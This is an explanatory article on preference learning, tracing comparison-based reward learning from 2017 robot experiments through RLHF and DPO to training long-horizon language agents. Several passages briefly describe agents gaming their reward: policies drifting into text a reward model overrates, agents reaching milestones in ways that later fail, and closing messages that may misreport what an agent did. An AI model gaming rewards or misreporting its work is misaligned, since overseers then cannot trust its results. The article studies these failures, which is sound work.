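# What preference learning for robots teaches about aligning language model agents

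## How does a machine learn a goal from comparisons?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a machine from comparisons. A person looks at two examples of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program learns from many of these choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and further training pushes the machine towards behaviour that scores highly. Roboticists developed the approach in the early 2010s for tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily specify it. Since about 2019 AI companies have applied it to language models, usually calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn text predictors into usable chat assistants.

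Learning from comparisons grew out of a practical difficulty in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring larger totals. Somebody has to supply the reward. In a video game, it can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula should be. A rough formula often produces behaviour that earns a high reward without getting the table clean. A person could instead demonstrate the task for the robot to imitate, but may have no way to demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a body quite unlike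 a human one. It is much easier for a person to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

### The vocabulary, on a robot and on a language agent

Hopper is a simulated robot with a single leg. Many times a second, its controller receives an observation (joint angles, speeds) and issues an action (how hard to drive each motor). The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that picks the action. A *trajectory* is the record of every observation and action in one attempt at the task, and a *segment* is a continuous stretch of a trajectory, such as a second and a half of hopping. A *query* is a request to judge which of two segments, shown as video clips, is better, and the *labeller* is whoever answers it.

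The *reward model* is a second neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a number. It learns to do this from the labeller's answers. The *true reward* is the standard the labeller cares about. In a simulated experiment, researchers can write the true reward down (for Hopper, roughly, move forward and don't fall), hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to grade the result. Outside simulation nobody has the formula, which is why researchers use comparisons.

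The same terms apply to a *language agent*, meaning a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The language model is the policy. The observation is the text so far, including the last tool's output, and the action is the next thing the model writes, such as a command to open a file, an edit or a closing message to the user. The trajectory is the whole log, which might be 200 steps long. A segment might be the fifteen steps in which the agent located the bug, and a query could pair them with fifteen steps from another attempt. The reward model is typically another language model, with its last layer changed to output a number instead of a word.

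### From choices to scores

Labellers give choices and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Applied to behaviour, it starts by giving each segment a score $R$, the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the segment's steps (the segment's *partial return*). The chance that the labeller prefers the first segment then depends on the two scores like this:

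$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Suppose the segments score 3 and 2. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, the predicted chance of preferring the first is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, and a one-point gap in score equals about 174 Elo points.

The right-hand form of the equation contains only the difference between the scores, so segments that score 103 and 102 also give 73%. This means comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training a policy on them.

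Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until its predicted percentages agree with what labellers chose. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the answers collected so far:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the labeller picked the first segment, the reverse if they picked the second, and both are one half for a tie. In the worked case, the labeller's choice adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss if they pick the first segment and 1.31 if they pick the second. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave the segment the labeller didn't pick, so the gradient is about 2.7 times as large for the surprising choice as for the expected one.

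That sensitivity is a problem when labellers make mistakes. If the scores differ by 10, the formula gives the lower-scoring segment almost no chance of being preferred, so a single careless click adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, and the careless click then adds only about 3.

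### The robotics work before 2017

People had been teaching controllers this way, on a small scale, for several years. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012) extended their 2011 method, which they had developed with robot swarms in mind, where a designer knows what the swarm should do but cannot write a reward for each robot. The robot performs, an expert says whether the new performance beats the best one so far, and the robot's program updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to show. *APRIL* described a trajectory by the share of time spent in each type of sensor-and-motor state, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small simulated problems: driving an underpowered car out of a valley and dosing a cancer treatment. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern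 and Tadepalli asked about pairs of short runs from the same starting state, most of them ten steps long, reasoning that an expert can take in a snippet more easily than a whole performance. Their expert was a program that compared each run with a hidden target policy. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues taught a simulated car how people wanted it to drive. Their reward combined a few hand-chosen features, and they computed each query to be as informative as possible. All of this work relied on compact descriptions of behaviour or of the policy, which were enough because the problems were small.

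### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, dropped the hand-chosen features and used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, which they trained in a loop.

The policy acts, and the system records the trajectories. At the start the policy is an untrained network, so Hopper twitches and falls over. Simulators commonly stop a run when the robot falls, and the timing of that stop can reveal information about the task. The team removed these early endings so that human answers were the only guidance.

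Next, the system cuts pairs of short clips from those trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. On the robot tasks, each clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 control steps. The person can choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discards the "can't tell" answers. The contractors who made the comparisons had only a sentence or two of instructions. For Hopper, they were told that the robot's centre should move to the right and that, if two clips were about equal on that, the one with the higher centre was better. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

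The system then refits its three reward models to all the robot-task answers received so far. Each model is trained on a different random resampling of those answers, and the reward is the average of their outputs. Disagreements between the models also help the system choose which pairs to show, as a section below explains.

Finally, the policy trains on the reward model's scores, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that would work just as well with a hand-written reward. As the policy changes, Hopper moves in new ways, the labeller compares segments of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The stages run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while the labeller decides. A quarter of the comparisons come from the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons falls as training goes on.

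A policy may need millions of steps of practice, far too many for a person to score. The reward model, a network that has learned to predict the person's choices, can score them all instead. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its surroundings.

### What 700 comparisons bought

The first test covered eight simulated robot tasks with known true rewards, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" run. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight, though training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from a simulated labeller, a program that always prefers the segment with more true reward, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned reward gives high scores earlier, to behaviour that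 usually leads to true reward later.

On every task except the ant, human answers were between half as useful as the simulated labeller's and equally useful. On the ant they were more useful. People were told to prefer an ant that stood upright, and this helped more than the small bonus for uprightness in the hand-written reward.

These results are good, but the goals were fairly easy. The true rewards in the robot tasks are simple functions of position and speed, and a much simpler reward model could have learned them. Each human-labelled curve also shows only one training run, and a researcher labelled the comparisons for two of the eight tasks. On seven Atari games, where the reward model had to work from raw images, results were mixed even with 5,500 human comparisons. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games. With human labellers, it never got past the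 first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

The better-known demonstration used tasks with no true reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries that took less than an hour of a person's time. Another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, learned to run on one leg from 800 queries. The researchers answered these queries themselves, so the labellers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted. Still, it is unclear how anyone would write a formula for a backflip, and people taught the robot to do one by choosing the better of two clips several hundred times.

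The team also found that people compared clips far more consistently than they gave them numerical scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model learned better from simulated comparisons than from the exact reward totals of the same segments, probably because those totals vary so widely that they are hard to predict. Five hours of labelling for an Atari game cost about 36 US dollars at the minimum wage, and the computing cost about 25 dollars.

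### From clips to whole answers

OpenAI researchers, several of them from the 2017 project, soon tried the method on text. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues showed in 2019 that about 5,000 human comparisons could steer the style in which a language model continued a passage. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Their labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss (36 pairs for nine answers). People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

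The mathematics carried over from robots to language models almost unchanged, except that the comparison no longer deals with a sequence of steps. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so strictly speaking an answer of 300 tokens is 300 actions. But the labeller compares complete answers, and the reward model takes the prompt and a complete answer and returns one number. The comparison therefore treats the whole answer as one action, and the trajectory is a single step long. Researchers don't have to decide where to cut a segment or how to weigh a good start against a poor finish, because the labeller's choice already takes the whole answer into account.

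Training on text required one addition, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model. Without this penalty, a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score drifts into odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers subtract the penalty from the score, and a constant, $\beta$, sets its weight.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues noticed in 2023 that this penalty makes the separate reward model unnecessary. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the penalty has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the reference model did, plus the constant. Both answers in a comparison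 share a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the constant cancels. What remains is the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the policy directly so that preferred answers gain probability relative to rejected ones.

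With $\beta$ at 0.1, a typical setting, reaching the 73% in the worked example requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to rise about 22,000-fold. Spread over a preferred answer of 200 tokens, that increase makes each token only about 5% more likely. The signal is coarse because the comparison doesn't show which of the 200 tokens made the answer better, so the loss acts on all of them.

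### Agents that work for hundreds of steps

Language agents, like robots, act over time. Developers run an agent by connecting a language model to a program, often called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or text. A long-horizon agent is one whose tasks take many dependent steps. Debugging a complex system is a typical example, since each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only given what the agent has already tried.

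The evaluation nonprofit METR measures such agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the agent is usually several times faster than the expert on tasks it completes. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news article on the update that cites *The Information*, reports that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that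 take a person about a working week.

Most of the training behind those numbers does not use comparisons. The leading companies publish little about their exact methods, but the outline is well known. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good work. It then attempts a task many times in a sealed-off copy of a computer system. A program checks each result, for example by running tests, and reinforcement learning makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. A reward computed by a program is a *verifiable reward*, and a later section discusses when it should replace comparisons. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. It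 is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Somebody still has to judge work of that kind, and much of how an agent behaves along the way. No test suite can establish whether the closing message gives a fair account of what the agent did, or whether the agent should have asked before it deleted a folder. Developers get these judgements from people and, increasingly, from other models that follow written guidelines. Comparisons are one of the main forms the judgements take, but a long agent run takes far more time to compare than a Hopper clip. At four seconds an answer, 700 comparisons of robot clips take about 47 minutes. If a labeller needs half an hour to read the log of one long agent run, and each comparison involves two logs, 700 comparisons take 700 hours.

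## How long a stretch of behaviour should be compared?

Labellers would get through long agent runs much faster if they saw only part of each one. This worked well with robots, where clips of a second or two were long enough. Nobody has found an equivalent length for language agents. The best evidence so far favours comparing sub-tasks, while keeping some signal from the result of the whole run.

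### Why robot clips last a second or two

A labeller has to work out what a clip shows (which way up the robot is, where it is heading) before judging how well the robot is doing. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even very short clips, so trimming them further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, which were one to two seconds long.

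The reward model learned significantly more per clip from longer clips, but significantly less per frame. Below the team's threshold, longer clips are therefore better, because the model learns more from each answer and the labeller needs hardly any extra time to judge them. Above it, doubling the length doubles the judging time without doubling what the model learns, so the labeller would do better to compare two pairs of short clips.

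The team also cut each segment to a single frame on the robot tasks, while keeping 700 comparisons. Results were much worse, and matching the original ones would have taken significantly more comparisons. A likely reason is that a pair of single frames covers only two steps of behaviour, while a pair of 1.5-second clips covers between 30 and 120. Human confusion cannot explain the drop, because a simulated labeller made the comparisons. In Atari games, people also often found longer clips easier to compare, because a single frame gives so little context.

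Before 2017, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked their expert to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each one took less than a tenth as long. Their tasks were also much harder, so the two studies are only roughly comparable.

Later robotics work often used segments of similar length. People labelling for *S-EPOA* (2024), a preference-learning method, also watched 1.5-second clips. But the value of a longer segment depends on the problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested segments of 1 to 20 steps with simulated labellers, and the benefit of extra length ranged from large to none.

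### Finding the step that mattered

Comparing long stretches makes it difficult to work out which actions brought about the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. An answer to "which is better?" has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a robot arm makes one bad move in a 40-step attempt. Identifying that move takes about 5.3 bits, so even an ideal series of yes-or-no questions could need six answers. Being told that the other attempt was better narrows the search far less than an ideal question would, because any of the 40 steps could still be the bad one.

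Many answers about long stretches carry much less than one bit of information, because the gap between two partial returns can grow large over many steps and make the answer predictable. If the labeller has a 99% chance of preferring one option, the answer carries about 0.08 bits.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out what this costs in a slightly different setting. Their labeller gives each segment a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. If an attempt has $H$ steps, each worth at most $r_{\max}$ in either direction, and the learner cuts it into $m$ equal segments, then their bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor

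$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

For a 40-step attempt with $r_{\max}$ at 0.25, the factor is about 148 with one verdict on the whole attempt, 3.5 with four segments and 1.6 with ten. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case. The logistic curve is almost flat at large totals, so one bad step in the middle barely changes the labeller's verdict. Using more segments reduces the factor but requires collecting more verdicts.

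If the labeller reports each segment's total reward instead of a thumbs up or down, cutting the attempt into more segments barely helps. This suggests that long segments make learning harder mainly because a thumbs up or down is coarse feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the theory to segments of unequal length, which the algorithm can choose as it goes.

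A reward model predicts each choice by adding up the scores of the steps in each stretch of behaviour, so it can learn the value of single steps even though nobody judges them one at a time. Similarly, someone who knew only which of two shopping baskets cost more could estimate the price of each item after comparing enough baskets with different contents.

Suppose one clip of Hopper shows a push-off, a forward lean and a stumble, and another shows an identical push-off and lean followed by a clean landing. The labeller prefers the second. The push-off and lean add the same amount to both totals and cancel, so the model can fit this answer only by scoring the landing above the stumble. Real clips never match this closely, but a neural network gives similar steps similar scores, and a stumble will turn up in many segments, alongside good steps in some and bad steps in others. Over hundreds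 of answers, the stumble's own effect stays constant while the effects of the steps around it vary. Cutting trajectories at different places helps by changing which steps appear together. If two things always occur together, no number of comparisons can separate their effects.

The usual reward model for chat gives a whole answer one score, so it has no step scores to add up. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a reward model to score each short, self-contained piece of an answer, then adds up the scores. The reward model learns from ordinary preferences between whole answers, so the labellers' task doesn't change. Language models trained this way performed competitively on three chat benchmarks, though a chat answer is far shorter than an agent's log.

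### When segments are too short

Even if shorter segments make credit assignment easier, they can be too short. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that a labeller judges a segment by the reward collected in it plus a guess about how well things will go afterwards. The shorter the segment, the more the judgement depends on the guess. But the same amount of behaviour yields fewer long segments, and each gives a noisier estimate of how to change the policy. The best length is therefore in between, and in a small experiment both extremes did worse.

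SP3O trains a policy directly from segment comparisons, without a reward model. In most tests on simulated robots and a language model, it beat other methods that don't use a reward model, and its lead grew as tasks got longer. However, it needs several answers to each query because it uses the share of labellers who preferred each segment.

Feedback on short stretches of behaviour can work much worse than feedback on whole trajectories. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026), a robot policy learns from quality labels based on measured scores, with no human comparisons. One version gave each trajectory a single label, and another labelled each step by the score over a window reaching eight steps to either side. On a manipulation task called Square, the policy succeeded 84.3% of the time with whole-trajectory labels and 48.0% with per-step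 labels. On Transport, a harder task, the figures were 13.3% and 3.7%. Using both kinds of label gave 71.0% on Square and 4.0% on Transport, worse than using whole-trajectory labels alone.

The local scores depended as much on the stage of the task as on how well the robot performed it. Approaching an object and inserting it produced different scores however well the robot did them. The researchers tried to correct for this by ranking segments only against others from the same tenth of the attempt, but the policy could still raise its local score without getting closer to finishing.

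Hopping and running largely avoid this problem, which is probably part of why such short clips worked in 2017. One second of running is much like the next, and the things that matter (speed, staying upright) are visible in any clip. Most work that people give to language agents is more like assembly, which has an order, so a movement that is right at one stage may be useless at another.

### Three sizes of comparison for a language agent

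A labeller can judge two seconds of a robot walking without knowing what came before or after. But an agent's tool call may make sense only much later. For example, an agent might read a settings file at step 12 and then, at step 62, use what it found to explain a failing test.

Mistakes can be just as hard to see in a short stretch of behaviour. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the log of an agent that had to put a cool mug in a cabinet in a simulated house. The agent found a mug, carried it to a cabinet and put it inside. Each of these steps looks right on its own, but the agent never cooled the mug in the fridge. It then decided that the task was complete and issued useless commands until it ran out of steps. A labeller who saw only the mug going into the cabinet would have had no reason to object.

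Gao and colleagues trained agents with DPO on pairs of three sizes.

A *trajectory-level* pair contains two complete attempts at the same task, one with a better result than the other. DPO trains on every action in both, so it also lowers the probability of any correct actions in the worse attempt.

In a *step-level* pair, the agent being trained takes over partway through a good attempt and continues to the end. Its continuation is then paired with the original one. The name is a little misleading, because the continuations may be many steps long. Both follow the same history, so the difference between them can't come from anything before the branch.

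*Sub-task* pairs also begin at a shared point but contain only a few actions each, such as going to the sink and washing an apple. Gao and colleagues score a sub-task by letting the agent continue several times from the point where the sub-task ends and counting how often it succeeds. In their example, the agent has washed the apple and must now put it in the fridge. It succeeds in two of three continuations, and in the third it tries to put the apple in without opening the door, so washing the apple scores 0.67. The experiments used five continuations for each sub-task.

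Their full method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), uses all three sizes together. It begins with short sub-tasks where one option is clearly better, then adds longer and closer cases. They tested it on household chores, online shopping and database queries, with limits of 30, 10 and 10 turns. These are the average scores for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Average score |
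|---|---|
| Imitation of good attempts only | 60.9 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 63.5 |
| Step-level DPO | 63.8 |
| HPL, attempts cut into three equal parts | 65.2 |
| HPL, a cut every three steps | 66.3 |
| HPL, cuts where the agent was unsure what to do | 66.9 |
| HPL, cuts chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 |

Step-level pairs barely beat trajectory-level ones, and the gap is within the variation between training runs. On the household tasks, generating the step-level pairs took about 750,000 calls to a language model, compared with 30,000 for the trajectory-level pairs. The sub-task pairs took roughly another 200,000.

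Adding sub-tasks brought a clearer gain, though not all of it came from the size of the pairs. When Gao and colleagues mixed easy and hard sub-tasks from the start, the average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 in a separate test, so the order of the examples accounted for much of the gain. Still, removing the sub-task pairs hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds. The paper also contains a proof that medium-sized groups of actions reduce noise with little loss of accuracy. The proof treats groups from the same attempt as independent, which is hard to accept when each sub-task builds on the last, so the experiments are better evidence.

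GPT-4o produced the good attempts and a program checked the results, so no person judged any of these pairs. The scores therefore indicate how much a model can learn from comparisons of each size when the labels are reliable. A later section covers whether people can supply reliable labels for long records.

### Whole-run verdicts get worse as tasks get longer

The clearest measurement of the credit problem in language agents comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. This training uses no comparisons, but one verdict still has to cover a whole run. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on household tasks with a common method called GRPO, which runs each task several times, compares each result with the group's average and gives every action in a run the same credit. The model succeeded on 76.7%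 of tasks that take at most four steps when done efficiently, 73.9% of those that take five to seven, and 53.5% of longer ones.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. First, between 39% and 47% of the training runs reached at least one sub-goal before failing, but earned the same zero as runs that achieved nothing. Second, the credit was inconsistent. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that the agent repeated in identical situations in different runs earned credit in one run and blame in another, depending on what happened later.

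Longer tasks are harder anyway, so the fall in success does not by itself show that the feedback caused it. There is stronger evidence from changing the feedback. On the same long tasks, success rose from 53.5% to 92.9% with the paper's method, BEACON. It uses a program to detect milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it, and cuts each run at those points. Steps that lead to a milestone earn a reward, with more for the steps closest to it, and the result of the whole run still counts.

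BEACON's cuts had to be in the right places. Average success over all household tasks was 91.4% with real milestones but only 74.2% with five random cut points, hardly better than the 72.8% that GRPO achieved without cuts. Placement mattered much less in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where cutting every three steps came within a point of letting GPT-4o choose the cuts on the 7-billion-parameter model. This is probably because BEACON rewards the agent for reaching a boundary, which isn't useful if the boundary is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues instead compare two continuations from the same point, which is informative wherever the cut falls.

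When Wang and colleagues rewarded milestones alone on the household tasks, without the signal from the whole run, success dropped to 23.4%, far below ordinary GRPO, because the agent learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. Much the same happened to the robot that trained on local scores. On the shopping tasks, where milestones track success more closely, the same change lowered success by only about eight points (75.6% to 67.9%). Milestones are also easy to detect in simulated houses, whereas in open-ended work somebody would have to decide what counts as progress.

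### Comparing two continuations from the same point

Christiano and colleagues could not assume they could put a robot into any state, so the two clips in a pair usually started differently. This makes the labeller's answer harder to interpret, since one robot may look better only because it was already upright when the clip began. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had avoided this problem in 2012 by starting both runs from the same state. This is possible in a simulator, but a real robot can't be returned to a state such as the middle of a fall.

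Developers can often do the equivalent with a language agent. If the agent works in a sealed-off copy of a computer system, they can save the files and the log at step 80 and run two different continuations from there. They can also start again and replay the first 80 actions. Gao and colleagues used replay to bring their environments to the chosen points, and running and resetting the environments took more time than waiting for the model.

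A shared starting point also suits DPO, because the unknown constant drops out of its loss only when both options follow the same prompt. For an agent in the middle of a task, the prompt is everything that has happened so far. Segments that start from different situations have different constants, which do not cancel. SP3O is one attempt to train on such pairs despite this.

*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests where the branches should go. The researchers took failed runs of tool-using agents, went back one step and checked whether the task could still succeed. In 95% of cases it could not. When they went back four steps, it still could not in 76%. The decisive mistake usually comes well before the end, so comparing different last steps of a failed run would waste most of the labels. The agent's own preferences are a poor guide to the right choice. At 49% of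 the points where the researchers could compare two tools, the one the agent preferred had the lower success rate.

An ordinary log records only the choice the agent made, and running the alternatives is slow and gives noisy results. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict which of several possible tool calls is most likely to lead to success. They drew its training pairs from a statistical simulator, another language model's judgements, and logs that reached similar situations and then diverged. Agents that used this model to choose their calls succeeded, on average, about ten percentage points more often than agents that used the best earlier method.

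However, the predictions were much weaker on long tasks. The correlation between predicted and observed differences in success was 0.90 on a benchmark that averages about three tool calls per task, but 0.31 on one that averages about 13. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but a drop this large suggests that the value of a single tool call is hard to predict when much of the task remains.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or buying something, and a live website may have changed by the time of the second continuation. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compare actions without restoring an earlier state. They run the same task several times, take the best and worst runs, and match each point in the good run to a similar point in the bad one, using the type of action, the tool and the agent's notes. They then use DPO to train the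 model to prefer the good run's action at every matched point. This needs little extra work, but the matched situations are only similar, and a poor step in the good run is still treated as the preferred one.

A shared starting point reduces how much human labellers have to read. If a 200-step log takes half an hour to read, two fifteen-step continuations take four and a half minutes, and 700 such comparisons take about 52 hours, compared with 700 hours for pairs of full logs. The labeller must also understand the situation at the branch, but only once for both continuations. If that takes ten minutes, the total rises to about 170 hours, and more than two-thirds of it is spent understanding the situation. By the rule that set the length of robot clips, fifteen steps is too short. A labeller who has already spent ten minutes on the situation might as well read thirty or forty steps of each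 continuation.

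## What does a preference between two stretches of behaviour measure?

A shared starting point makes two continuations easier to compare, but it doesn't settle what a labeller's choice between them measures. The usual training method assumes that people choose by adding up the rewards inside each segment. In tests, people's choices were better explained by how close each segment came to the best that was possible. Training on the wrong assumption still often works, for reasons that are now fairly well understood, but it can also give an agent an accidental incentive to stop too early or never to stop.

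### Three ways to score a segment

The usual score in the Bradley–Terry formula is partial return, with $r_t$ standing for the reward at step $t$:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t$$

Two alternatives also consider what a segment leads to. Both use the value of a situation, $V^*(s)$, which is the total reward an agent could expect from situation $s$ onwards if it acted as well as possible. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. *Regret* adds up how much each action gives away:

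$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

It is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. *Change in expected return* compares the agent's prospects before and after the segment, and counts what it collected on the way:

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Either can replace partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula. Regret goes in with a minus sign, because less of it is better.

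*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the difference with a vehicle that loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, so the vehicle's best possible total is −10. In one segment it moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. But after two steps towards the goal, the best possible total is still −10, while after two steps away it is −14. The segments have regrets of 0 and 4, so a labeller who judges by regret would prefer the first about 98% of the time. The researchers suspect most readers would also prefer the first.

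Regret and change in expected return always agree when each action has only one possible result, but they can differ when results depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and has a 1% chance of paying 100. Buying it loses one point on average, so the best decision is not to buy.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
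| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| Buys a ticket and wins | 98 | 1 | 98 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Doesn't buy a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A labeller who judges outcomes will prefer buying a winning lottery ticket to buying none, but one who judges decisions will prefer buying none.

Both alternatives make the strong assumption that the labeller knows how well the agent could have done. Assmus and colleagues raise this objection to regret. Their own model, described in the previous section, assumes only that the labeller can tell where the policy on screen is heading, which people may learn from watching it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) goes further and replaces $V^*$ with the labeller's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. A labeller who prefers an approach that will fail may want the same result as everyone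 else but be mistaken about where the approach leads.

### What people chose in a delivery game

The main human evidence comes from a game in *Models of human preference*, in which a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point, a roadblock subtracts 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants recruited online learned these rules, with points presented as dollars, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

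They measured how well each rule predicted people's choices, using the cross-entropy loss from the first section. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving each choice people made a 50%, 54% or 57% chance, respectively. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well.

A separate check also suggests that people look beyond the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, choices still correlated with how much each route had improved the van's prospects. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups large enough to test.

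The researchers also learned rewards from batches of the answers. With batches of about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. To do this well, the partial return model needed a second set of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its results. Without them, it produced driving worse than random moves.

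Participants already knew the reward, so the experiment could isolate how people make choices when they know the goal, but real labellers often have to work out what they want as they go. Each move in the game also had only one possible result, so the data cannot be used to distinguish regret from change in expected return.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

A preference model is *identifiable* if a learner could work out the best way to behave from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, made by a labeller who follows that model. *Models of human preference* proves that the regret model is identifiable and that partial return is not in several common situations.

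Preferences based on regret can identify an optimal policy, given enough answers. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is the best available, and positive regret otherwise. The zero-regret segments therefore rank highest, and they show which actions are best in each situation. This holds even if the labeller makes random mistakes, as long as they prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time.

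Partial return can fail even if the labeller never makes a mistake. Suppose the choice is between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 points and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but if the prize were 9, it would lose half a point on average. In both cases, a labeller who compares outcomes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing. A labeller who judges by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, however the gamble turned out.

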